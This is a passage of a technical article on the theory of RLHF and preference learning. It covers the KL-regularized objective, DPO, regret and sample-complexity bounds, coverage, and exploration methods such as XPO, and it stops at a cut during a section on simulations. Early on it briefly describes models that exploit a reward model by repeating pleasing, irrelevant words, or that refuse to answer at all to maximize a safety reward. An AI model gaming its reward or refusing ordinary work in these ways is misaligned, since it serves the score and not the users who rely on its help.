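# Testing the theoretical guarantees of RLHF and preference learning against experiments

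## Preference learning, regret and sample complexity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. It became a standard step in training chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 2, largely because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one or score one. Labels cost money, so the theory of RLHF has focused on how many comparisons an algorithm needs before its model comes close to the best attainable, and how much quality it loses while it is still learning.

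Theorists have answered both questions for a range of algorithms, usually with an experiment alongside the proof. It can be hard to tell what such an experiment confirms, because an algorithm can work for a different reason than the one the theorem gives, or work for that reason but improve faster or more slowly than the theorem's rate. Distinguishing these cases requires careful definitions, since several quantities in the theorems differ more from the everyday idea of a good model than their names suggest.

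### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good demonstrations. This produces the reference policy, π_ref, where a policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Next, they sample two responses to each of many prompts, ask labelers which they prefer, and fit a reward model, a network that assigns each response a number and tends to give the preferred response the higher one. Last, a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that its responses score well, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

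Most of the theory treats the prompt as a context and the complete response as a single action. This makes RLHF a contextual bandit problem, in which the learner picks an action, gets feedback on that action only, and moves on to a new context. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because the model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness as it generates a response.

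The theory also needs a link between rewards and labels. Nearly always it is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, and labels can't reveal the absolute level of the rewards. The scale of the rewards does affect the probabilities. Many proofs assume rewards between 0 and 1, which implies that a response with the highest possible reward still loses 27% of its comparisons with one that has the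 lowest. These proofs therefore assume noisy labels and don't cover a judge who almost always prefers one model's answers.

### The KL-regularized objective

A policy that simply maximizes a fitted reward tends to go wrong. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer avoids answering at all, and of models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them highly. Hence the penalty. The KL-regularized objective is

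J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy puts weight on responses that the reference policy seldom gives. The number β sets the price of departure. Readers who compare bounds across papers should check the notation first: many theorists write η for 1/β, while Xiong and colleagues write η for β itself.

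The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and many others before them have used:

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) is the sum of the weights, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result back into J. For a single prompt this gives

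J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π = π⋆. So the best attainable value is β log Z, and every other policy falls short of it by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). Xiong and colleagues prove the same identity as a lemma for any reward function.

The example used from here on has one prompt and two possible responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0. The reference policy gives the better response with probability 0.1, and β is 0.5. The better response gets a reweighting factor of e² ≈ 7.39 and the worse one a factor of 1, so the weights are 0.739 and 0.9, and Z is 1.639. The optimal policy therefore gives the better response with probability 0.739/1.639, or about 0.451. Its objective value is 0.5 · ln 1.639, or about 0.247. Calculating this directly gives the same value, since the expected reward is 0.451 and the penalty is half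 of a KL divergence of 0.408. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its objective value is its expected reward of 0.1, which is 0.147 below the optimum.

Nothing has gone wrong in this calculation, and yet the optimal policy gives the worse response more than half the time.

### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, reads the formula for π⋆ backwards. If a reward function determines an optimal policy, then a policy determines the reward function for which it would be optimal:

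r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the policy, the reference policy and the labels. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l it is

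−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

In the two-response example, the optimal policy has β log(0.451/0.1) = 0.753 for the better response and β log(0.549/0.9) = −0.247 for the worse one. The difference, 1, is the true difference in reward. A model that minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited data on both responses would reach this policy without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push when the policy's implicit ranking of the pair is more wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate.

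DPO's equivalence with the three-phase pipeline holds under ideal conditions. The DPO loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so the policy's behavior on other responses depends on how the network generalizes. Song and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can end up at an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy when the data leave some responses out. PPO does not have this weakness, because it samples new responses during training and can measure the KL penalty on them directly.

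### Where the labels come from

In offline learning, the algorithm trains on a fixed set of response pairs, usually sampled from the reference policy and labelled before training starts. In fully online learning, people label new responses from the model as it trains. In each round of the protocol that Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, the current policy π_t receives a prompt and produces two responses, an annotator picks one, the pair joins the dataset, and the algorithm computes π_{t+1} from all the data collected so far. Online DPO follows this protocol with the DPO loss. Iterative methods fall between offline and fully online learning, collecting a large batch of pairs from each policy and updating the policy only a few times. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind Claude and Llama 2 also worked iteratively, repeating the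 process roughly every week, and the Llama 2 team kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout.

"Online" has a second meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. Song and colleagues call PPO online because it keeps generating new responses. However, the scores on those responses come from a reward model that developers fitted once to a fixed set of labels. This procedure adds no new human information, so it is offline for a theorem about the number of labels.

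Online algorithms also differ in how they find new responses. Online DPO explores passively, relying on the randomness of the current policy. Optimistic exploration adds a bonus that favours responses whose reward might be high. XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, does this with one extra term in the DPO loss. It also samples only one response in each pair from the current policy and takes the other from the reference policy.

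### Gap, regret and the number of labels

The suboptimality gap of a policy is J(π⋆) − J(π), the amount by which it misses the best value of the regularized objective. Regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies that the learner used along the way:

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π⋆) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1, …, T

Sample complexity is the number of labels that suffices for a gap of at most ε. Halving ε requires four times as many labels if the gap shrinks like 1/√n in the number of labels n, and twice as many if it shrinks like 1/n. Theorists have proved bounds of both kinds for RLHF. Running T rounds with m comparisons per round takes mT labels, so when a curve is plotted against "iterations", the iteration count has to be multiplied by m to get the number of labels.

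An online learner shows people two responses per round, but regret usually covers only one of them, so low regret doesn't mean that the labelers saw mostly good answers. In *Iterative Preference Learning*, the first response comes from a "main agent" and the second from an "enhancer", which can be arbitrarily bad as long as the comparison is informative. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) likewise sums the suboptimality gaps of the learned policy alone, although half of the responses in its protocol come from the reference policy.

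A regret bound implies a sample complexity bound because the smallest of T numbers cannot exceed their average. If the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 200, the average gap to the optimum is at most 0.02, so at least one of the 10,000 policies lies within 0.02 of the optimum. In general, some policy has a gap of at most Regret(T)/T, and setting this ratio equal to ε and solving for T gives the sample complexity. The average gap shrinks like 1/√T if regret grows like √T, and like (log T)/T if regret grows like log T.

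The argument does not show which policy is the good one. XPO returns the best policy of the run, which Xie and colleagues say can be found with validation data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) instead picks one of the past policies at random, so that the expected gap equals the average. (With the KL penalty, this random mixture does at least as well as the average, since the penalty is convex in the policy.) Neither method gives a guarantee for the final policy. In the run above, the last of the 10,000 policies could have a gap of 0.4 without contradicting the bound. An experiment that scores only the last checkpoint therefore tests something the theorem does not cover, unless there is a separate proof for the last iterate.

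### Low regret with low reward

Since J contains the penalty, so do the gap and the regret. The reward gap between two policies is a different quantity, namely the difference in their expected reward with no penalty at all. The example separates them:

| Policy | Chance of the better response (= expected reward) | KL from the reference policy | Objective value | Suboptimality gap | Shortfall from the maximum reward |
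|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.900 |
| Optimal policy | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.247 | 0 | 0.549 |
| Always the better response | 1.000 | 2.303 | −0.151 | 0.398 | 0 |

A learner that uses the optimal policy for the regularized objective over 1,000 rounds has zero regularized regret, but it earns 549 fewer units of reward than a policy that always picks the better response. Any user would choose the second policy, yet it does worse on the regularized objective than the reference policy from which training began. Regularized and ordinary regret can therefore rank policies in opposite orders. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) qualify their own results in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* by noting that, under strong regularization, an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularized regret might not achieve the best ordinary regret.

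For a single prompt, any policy falls short of the maximum reward by at most its suboptimality gap plus β · log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference policy gives the best response. This follows because a policy that always gives the best response cannot have a higher value of J than π⋆, which maximizes J. With β = 0.5 and p = 0.1, the extra term is 1.15. This exceeds the example's reward range of 1, so even a suboptimality gap of zero guarantees nothing about raw reward there. A β of 0.5 is large relative to that range, however. With β = 0.05, the extra term drops to 0.115, and the optimal policy picks the better response almost every time. Xie and colleagues let β shrink as the number of rounds grows in order to get results about unregularized reward. Their proof allows this, but many others do not, because of coverage.

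### Coverage and coverability

An algorithm can't learn the reward of a response that never appears in the data. Coverage measures how much probability the data-collecting policy gives to the responses that a good policy would produce. The usual measure is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), where a large ratio means poor coverage. Papers differ in which policies π they include. Song and colleagues define global coverage as an upper bound on the ratio for every policy, and local coverage as an upper bound for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO and similar offline methods need global coverage to reach the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for PPO-style training. The weakest version bounds the ratio only for the optimal policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) use this version, which they call single-policy concentrability, in *On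 the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*.

For the two-response example, the global figure is 1/0.1 = 10, because one possible policy always gives the better response. The single-policy figure is 0.451/0.1, or about 4.5. Wu and colleagues point out that the single-policy figure has a ceiling, because when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate for the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 485 million at β = 0.05, so a bound containing it holds in both cases but is useful in practice only in the first. A theorist who wants a useful bound at small β, where the result also bears on raw reward, therefore needs something other than the reference policy's coverage.

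Coverability is one candidate. It asks what coverage the best possible data distribution could achieve for all policies in the class at once, whether or not anybody knows that distribution. Xie and colleagues introduced it in the 2022 paper for reinforcement learning in general, and the XPO paper carries it over to whole responses:

C_cov = min over distributions μ of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), over all policies π in the class and all responses y

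In the example, the best choice of μ is an even split between the two responses, which gives a coverability of 2. If the reference policy gives the better response once in a million times instead of once in ten, global coverage worsens from 10 to a million, but coverability is still 2 because it doesn't depend on the reference policy. A learner that relies on chance to find the better response will rarely see it, while one that deliberately tries responses it hasn't seen needs only a few rounds. This difference is the argument for optimistic exploration, and it is why the XPO guarantee scales with coverability.

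The theorem assumes that coverability is small, but doesn't show that this holds for real language models. For responses of H tokens from a vocabulary of A tokens, the only upper bound on coverability that holds without further assumptions is A^H, which is astronomically large. Xie and colleagues observe that coverability can be far smaller when the policies in the class resemble one another or are fairly random.

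### Preferences without a reward

All of this assumes that a reward exists. The general preference model assumes only a probability P(y beats y′ | x) for each pair of responses, where P(y beats y′ | x) and P(y′ beats y | x) sum to one. Bradley–Terry is a special case. The general model allows cycles, which can arise even when no individual's preferences are cyclic. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) constructs a cycle from three equally large groups and three responses, A, B and C. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B; each group is indifferent about the other pairs. Across the whole population, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each with probability 2/3.

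No reward function fits such a population. If one fits a Bradley–Terry model anyway, response A gets the highest reward when there is a slight shortage of the first group, and B does when there is a slight surplus. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore switches from always choosing A to always choosing B after a tiny change in who answered the survey. Even so, most theoretical works model feedback in a way that imposes transitivity, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

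Munos and colleagues seek the equilibrium of a game instead of maximizing a reward. Two players each choose a policy, and each receives the probability that its response wins. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Here both players end up with the same policy, which no opponent beats more than half the time. In the cyclic population, this policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. With a KL penalty on both players, the equilibrium is unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes this to the penalty making the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. The guarantee of winning at least half the time then holds only approximately, to the extent that the KL terms are negligible, as *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) notes.

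The duality gap replaces the suboptimality gap. For a policy π, it is the payoff of the best opponent against π minus the payoff of π against its worst opponent, and it is zero only at the equilibrium. Consider the policy that always answers A in the cyclic population, ignoring the penalty. An opponent who always answers B beats it two thirds of the time, so the duality gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Some theorists use a one-sided gap, which is the equilibrium value of one half minus the policy's worst-case payoff, or 1/6 in this example. Wu and colleagues define regret under the general preference model as a sum of these one-sided gaps. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the symmetry of the game to show that a one-sided gap of ε implies a duality gap of at most 2ε, so a bound on either gap also bounds the other, up to a factor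 of two.

Both versions are awkward to measure because they depend on the worst opponent. The policy that always answers A, for example, wins two out of three comparisons against an opponent who always answers C, and would look strong from that record alone.

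## What the theorems predict

The guarantees for online RLHF differ mainly over whether a learner needs optimistic exploration or can manage with passive exploration. Xie and colleagues proved a guarantee for XPO, their optimistic algorithm, and gave an example in which online DPO, which explores passively, fails.

### The bonus in XPO

In every round, XPO chooses the policy in its class Π that minimizes

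DPO loss on all labels so far + α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

where ỹᵢ is the response that the reference policy supplied in round i, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy and so frees probability for others.

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy shows why this amounts to optimism. For every response y to a prompt,

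V⋆ = r(y) − β log [π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)]

where V⋆ = β log Z is the best attainable value. A policy that gives a familiar response less probability therefore acts as if the best attainable value were higher. In the two-response example, the optimal policy gives the worse response a probability of 0.549, which corresponds to the true V⋆ of 0.247. A policy that gives it only 0.1 acts as if V⋆ were 1.10, which is more than the highest reward on offer. If such optimism is right, the learner collects a high reward. If it is wrong, labels on the new responses correct it.

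The proof makes this precise by splitting the gap in two. Let r̂(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] be the reward that a policy π implies, up to a constant. Then for any policy π,

J(π⋆) − J(π) = E_ref[β log π(y) − β log π⋆(y)] + ( E_π[r̂(y) − r(y)] − E_ref[r̂(y) − r(y)] )

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses and E_π over the learner's own. The expression before the plus sign, the optimism term, is positive when the learner gives the reference policy's responses too much probability, and the bonus holds it down. The expression in parentheses is a prediction error: it compares implied with true reward differences, on pairs with one response from the learner and one from the reference policy. XPO sends annotators exactly such pairs.

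The policy that gives the better response probability 0.9 and the worse one 0.1 has a gap of 0.226, which is the sum of an optimism term of −0.732 and a prediction error of 0.958. The policy implies a reward difference of 2.2, but the true difference is 1. The whole gap comes from this mistake, which labels can correct.

One difficulty remains. The annotators have judged responses from earlier policies, while the prediction error concerns the current one. Coverability closes this gap in the argument, because it limits how often a new policy can put a lot of probability on responses that its predecessors hardly tried. The result is that after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy of the run satisfies

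J(π⋆) − J(π) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T )

Here R_max is the reward range, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, C_cov is its coverability, and ≲ hides an unspecified constant. V_max caps the size of the implied rewards r̂(y) for every policy in the class. Each round yields one label. Neither β nor the reference policy's coverage appears explicitly in the bound.

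Besides the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy and that XPO minimizes its objective exactly. Exact minimization is a strong assumption because the bonus makes the objective non-convex in general. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β approaches zero, which is also when deliberate exploration matters most.

The theorem also requires a tiny α. With R_max = V_max = 5, coverability 10, log|Π| = 100, β = 0.05 and 100,000 rounds, α is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times an unspecified constant. Ignoring that constant, a response with a log-probability of −200 would change the objective by about 5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas a pair that the policy cannot rank contributes 0.69 to the DPO loss. Unless the constant is enormous, XPO with this α has practically no bonus. An experiment with a noticeable bonus therefore tests the idea behind the theorem,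 but with a different α from the one the theorem requires.

### When chance is not enough

In Proposition 2.1, Xie and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and two responses in which the passive exploration of online DPO fails. If β is below log(2)/8 (about 0.087), there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first exp(1/(8β))/2 rounds has a gap of at least 1/8. That is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. The proposition does not apply at β = 0.1.

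A weaker penalty (a smaller β) makes learning harder because it allows the optimal policy to rely on rarer responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives the better response once in a million times. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy gives this response about 7 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it loses almost nothing. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. A learner that stays at the reference policy then has a gap of 0.31, and if it samples two responses per round, it needs about 500,000 rounds on average to see the better one. The XPO bound, which depends on coverability, is unaffected.

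Xie and colleagues note that the same conclusion holds for iterative and offline DPO. They also report that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop exploration even when the reference policy has good coverage. One noisy label is enough to cause this. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between the two responses and β is 0.05. The first label on a pair containing both responses favours the worse one with probability 27%. If the learner then fits the largest allowed reward difference in the wrong direction, it gives the better response a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. After that, nearly all of its pairs consist of two copies of the worse response, so their labels carry no information. Drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy avoids this problem.

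The values of β in these results mean little without the scale of the rewards, since the optimal policy depends only on r/β. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite an optimal β of about 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Proposition 2.1 appears to be severe in this range, but that depends on how widely InstructGPT's rewards varied. The proposition also requires an unfavourable reference policy, and it does not establish how often real ones are that bad.

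### The price of a wide reward range

The factor exp(2R_max) in the XPO bound becomes exp(4R_max) when the bound is solved for the number of labels. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute it instead to the choice of opponent.

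Two good responses with rewards of 5 and 6 win 99.3% and 99.8% of their comparisons against a response with reward 0, so an annotator has to judge many pairs before the difference shows. When the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. The logistic curve is nearly flat where one response is much better than the other, so a small error in the estimated win probability there corresponds to a large error in reward. A learner that always compares its responses with those of a weak reference policy has this problem.

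SE-POPO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, learns over about R_max intervals. The opponent is fixed within each interval, and the policy learned in that interval becomes the next opponent. The bonus rewards a high estimated probability of beating the current opponent rather than a high estimated reward. Even a poor opponent lets the learner improve on it by a constant amount of reward, so after about R_max intervals the opponent is good enough to be informative. A lemma then shows that as long as a response's reward is at most 1 unit higher than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability. This factor is linear in R_max, whereas the factor in older analyses is exponential.

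The resulting sample complexity is of order d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the preference model and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. With R_max = 5, d = 10, log|R| = 100 and ε = 0.5, this comes to about 3 × 10⁸ labels. Doubling the reward range to 10 multiplies this requirement by 128, while doubling both the reward range and V_max multiplies the XPO requirement by about two billion.

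Some of this improvement comes with a change in the problem being solved. Chen and colleagues measure the reward gap between the reward-maximizing policy and the learned one instead of the suboptimality gap. They also require β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so over a million rounds it would have to fall well below 0.001 in units of reward. The main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, which is a poor fit for a logistic curve, although an appendix extends the theorem to more general models. Still, the result contradicts the view that exponential dependence on the reward range is unavoidable under Bradley–Terry.

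Li and Yan proved lower bounds for specific sampling schemes. Their example against XPO-style sampling has three responses with rewards r_max, r_max − 2 and 0, and a reference policy that almost always gives the worst one. The learner's response then wins every comparison, so the labels never separate the best response from the runner-up. For any strength of the bonus, the gap stays at or above 0.01 for min{κ, exp(r_max)/2} rounds with probability at least 1/64, where 1/κ is the reference probability of each good response. With κ large enough, this is 74 rounds at r_max = 5 and about 11,000 at r_max = 10. A gap of 0.01 in one run out of 64 is a mild failure, but it shows that the exponential in the XPO bound comes partly from the algorithm, not only from the proof.

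Li and Yan's example against VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization), an optimistic method by Cen and colleagues, is more damaging. VPO draws both responses from the current policy and measures its optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy. The example has three responses with rewards of 1, 0 and 0, a uniform reference policy, and a calibration policy that favours the best response. If the best response does not come up in the first round, VPO has no data on how the other two compare with it. VPO then optimistically treats at least one of them as being as good as possible, so it keeps comparing those two with each other and gets no information about how either compares with the best one. With a probability of at least 0.16, the gap stays above 1/2 for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the highest reward that VPO allows for. The failure is due to optimism, since coverage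 is perfect in this example.

As a remedy, Li and Yan propose comparing each new policy with its immediate predecessor and measuring optimism relative to the current policy. For problems without prompts, they prove regret of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)). The bound depends only polynomially on the number of responses and the reward range, and it includes a factor κ^β for a poorly matched reference policy. The exponent of T is 0.51 at β = 0.05 and 0.60 at β = 0.5, so stronger regularization slows learning in this theorem. They conjecture that any method without exponential factors must have a slower rate of this kind.

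### Logarithmic regret

By contrast, results that exploit the KL penalty show that regret can grow far more slowly than √T. The suboptimality gap equals β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), and a KL divergence is flat near its minimum, so small errors in the estimated rewards produce a very small gap. In the two-response example, overestimating the reward difference by 0.1 gives a gap of 0.0025, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives a gap of 0.010, four times as large. Statistical errors typically shrink like 1/√t, so the gap shrinks like 1/t, and summing over T rounds gives regret that grows like log T. Without the penalty, the loss from a wrong choice is proportional to the error itself, and summing 1/√t gives √T.

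Ji and colleagues credit Zhao and colleagues with the first logarithmic regret bound, published in 2025 for an optimistic algorithm called KL-UCB. The bound is proportional to 1/β. KL-UCB adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each response it has seldom tried, then adopts the optimal policy for these inflated rewards. It receives noisy rewards directly, and these are easier to learn from than comparisons.

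Wu and colleagues then showed that the bonus is not necessary for the rate. Their greedy learner fits a reward function to the labels by maximum likelihood and adopts the optimal policy for it as it stands, taking its second response from the reference policy. This is essentially XPO with α = 0. Its regret is of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ)

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new data can surprise a learner that has already fitted all the old data. The proof assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues obtain the same order under the general preference model, where the best earlier result implied √T.

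The greedy bound seems to conflict with Proposition 2.1, since the bound implies that learning without a bonus is efficient and the proposition implies that it can take exponentially long. They are compatible because the greedy bound includes a factor of exp(1/β), which allows for the time needed to sample a rare response. The same factor caps how far the optimal policy can raise a response's probability, so any response that matters appears in samples from the reference policy after about exp(1/β) draws. At β = 0.01, Proposition 2.1 implies that online DPO accumulates a regret of at least about 17,000 over 134,000 rounds, while the factor in the greedy bound is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, so both results easily hold. "Provably efficient" here describes growth in T at a fixed β, and the constant includes the wait for a rare response.

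Which guarantee is stronger therefore depends on β. Take rewards between 0 and 1, V_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, and set both coverability and eluder dimension to 10 and both logarithms to 100. Ignoring constants, the XPO bound requires 22 million labels at any β. The greedy bound requires 74,000 at β = 0.5 but 5 × 10¹² at β = 0.05, and the two cross near β = 0.13. (Ji and colleagues list the greedy bound with a larger factor, exp(2/β)/β, which would move the crossing to a higher β.)

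The fast rate holds for any strongly convex penalty, meaning one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic, and not only for the KL divergence. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove this for general preferences in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. In their model, the probability that one response beats another depends on a bilinear function of the two responses' features, so preferences can be cyclic. They show that the one-sided duality gap of a greedy policy is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. Greedy sampling then has regret of order (1/β) · d⁴ · log²T / C_min or d² · √(T/C_min), whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features. Neither bound is exponential in 1/β, but C_min comes from an assumption that the available responses cover the feature space, and both bounds grow without limit as it approaches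 zero.

### Two regimes

If regularized regret grows like log T and unregularized regret like √T, there should be a transition as β shrinks. Ji and colleagues located it for bandits with K responses and no prompts. They proved upper bounds for KL-UCB and nearly matching lower bounds for every possible algorithm:

| | Strong regularization, β ≥ √(K/T) | Weak regularization, β ≤ √(K/T) |
|---|---|---|
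| Regret of KL-UCB, at most | (K/β) · log²T | √(KT · log T) |
| Worst-case regret of any algorithm, at least | (K/β) · log(β²T/K) | √(KT) |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms of K and 1/δ. A rough calculation explains the boundary. After T rounds, a learner has tried each response about T/K times, so it can't reliably detect reward differences smaller than about Δ = √(K/T). Missing a difference of that size adds regret of about Δ per round if the penalty is negligible, and about Δ²/β if the penalty dominates. These are equal when Δ = β, which is when T = K/β².

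For a fixed β, regret first grows like √T, then slows towards logarithmic growth after about K/β² rounds. With four responses (K = 4), this change comes after about 16 rounds at β = 0.5, 1,600 at β = 0.05 and 40,000 at β = 0.01. Someone who stops a run at β = 0.01 after 10,000 rounds could see a √T curve and wrongly conclude that the logarithmic theorem is false. The theorem covers noisy rewards, and the change could come at a different point with preference labels.

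### What an experiment can test

Experiments cannot test the absolute numbers in practice. With R_max = V_max = 5, coverability 10, log|Π| = 100 and ε = 0.5, the XPO bound requires about 2 × 10¹⁴ labels before constants and logarithms of T. The factor log²T alone raises this more than a thousandfold. The value of 100 for log|Π| is also low, since counting every possible setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters gives about 9 × 10¹⁰. Llama 2's 1.5 million open-source comparisons are far fewer than the bound requires. By contrast, Li and Yan's lower bound for XPO-style sampling at the same reward range covers only 74 rounds. An XPO run could therefore reach the target after ten thousand labels or ten billion and be compatible with both results. Even a run that needed more than 2 × 10¹⁴ labels would not refute the XPO bound, because the theorem does not state its constant.

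What remains is how performance scales. Dividing each regret bound by T puts the results on a common footing:

| Learner | Average gap after T rounds | Effect of β | Effect of reward range |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | 1/√T | none explicit | exp(2R_max) |
| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | 1/√T, for raw reward | β must shrink with T | R_max^3.5 |
| Comparison with predecessor (Li and Yan) | T^(−1/(β+2)) | slower rate at larger β | polynomial |
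| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | (log T)/T | exp(1/β) | fixed at 1 |
| KL-UCB, reward feedback (Ji and colleagues) | 1/√T, then (log²T)/T | 1/β after the bend | fixed at 1 |
| Greedy sampling, general preferences (Lee and colleagues) | smaller of 1/√T and (log²T)/T | at most 1/β | no reward |

The rate in T is the easiest of these to check when the optimum is known. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, regret of order √T grows tenfold, regret of order log T grows by half, and regret at Li and Yan's rate for β = 0.5 grows by a factor of 16. But upper bounds only limit how large regret can get, so a learner that beats its bound on an easy problem is consistent with the theorem without confirming the rate. To test a rate, an experimenter has to search for hard problems, for example by varying the reward differences and recording the worst regret at each T.

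The effects of β and coverage are best tested together, because passive exploration fails when β is small and coverage is poor. The test is to make the best response rarer under the reference policy while keeping the set of responses, and hence coverability, the same. At small β, the number of rounds online DPO needs should then grow roughly in inverse proportion to the response's probability, while the XPO bound predicts no such growth. At large β, neither algorithm should need many more rounds, because the optimal policy gives little probability to a response that is rare under the reference policy.

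Testing the effect of reward range requires a different experiment, one that widens the range and uses either the original reference policy or a recent version of the learner as the opponent. By Chen and colleagues' argument, the reference policy should become an uninformative opponent as the range grows, with or without a bonus.

Finally, the theorems rank the algorithms, though only under stated conditions. When the reference policy covers the good responses and β is moderate, greedy and optimistic learners should improve at the same rate and differ by at most a constant factor. Optimistic learners should do clearly better when β is small and the best response is rare. If XPO wins where good responses are already common, the result favours the algorithm, but the coverability argument doesn't explain it.

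## Simulations with a known optimal policy

In a small bandit problem, with only six or forty possible responses and a reward function the experimenter wrote, the best attainable value of the objective is easy to compute. Nobody can compute it for a language model, because that would require the true reward of every possible response. Small bandit problems are the only setting where researchers can calculate regret instead of estimating it from a proxy, so they allow the most direct test of the theorems.

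### From an invented preference to a regret curve

The experimenter first draws a set of responses, each described by a feature vector, and a hidden parameter that turns features into rewards or win probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry simulation by Wu and colleagues, the prompt x and the response a are each vectors of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward is xᵀWa for a random 5 × 5 matrix W. The learner is given this formula but not W.

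Next comes the target. Under Bradley–Terry, the optimal policy follows directly from the reweighting formula, since Z is a sum of only six terms. The general preference model has no such shortcut, because each response's weight at the equilibrium depends on how often it beats the equilibrium policy itself:

π(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(P(a beats π)/β) / Z

Wu and colleagues solve this by iteration. They start from some policy, compute how often each response beats it, reweight the reference policy accordingly, and repeat. Whether this works depends on β. In the cyclic population of three groups described earlier, with a uniform reference policy, each step shrinks a small error about tenfold at β = 1. At β = 0.05, each step nearly doubles the error, so the iteration never settles at the equilibrium. Lee and colleagues, who tested values of β down to 0.0001, handled weak penalties by solving the game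 with a strong penalty first, then weakening the penalty in stages and moving only part of the way to the new policy at each step.

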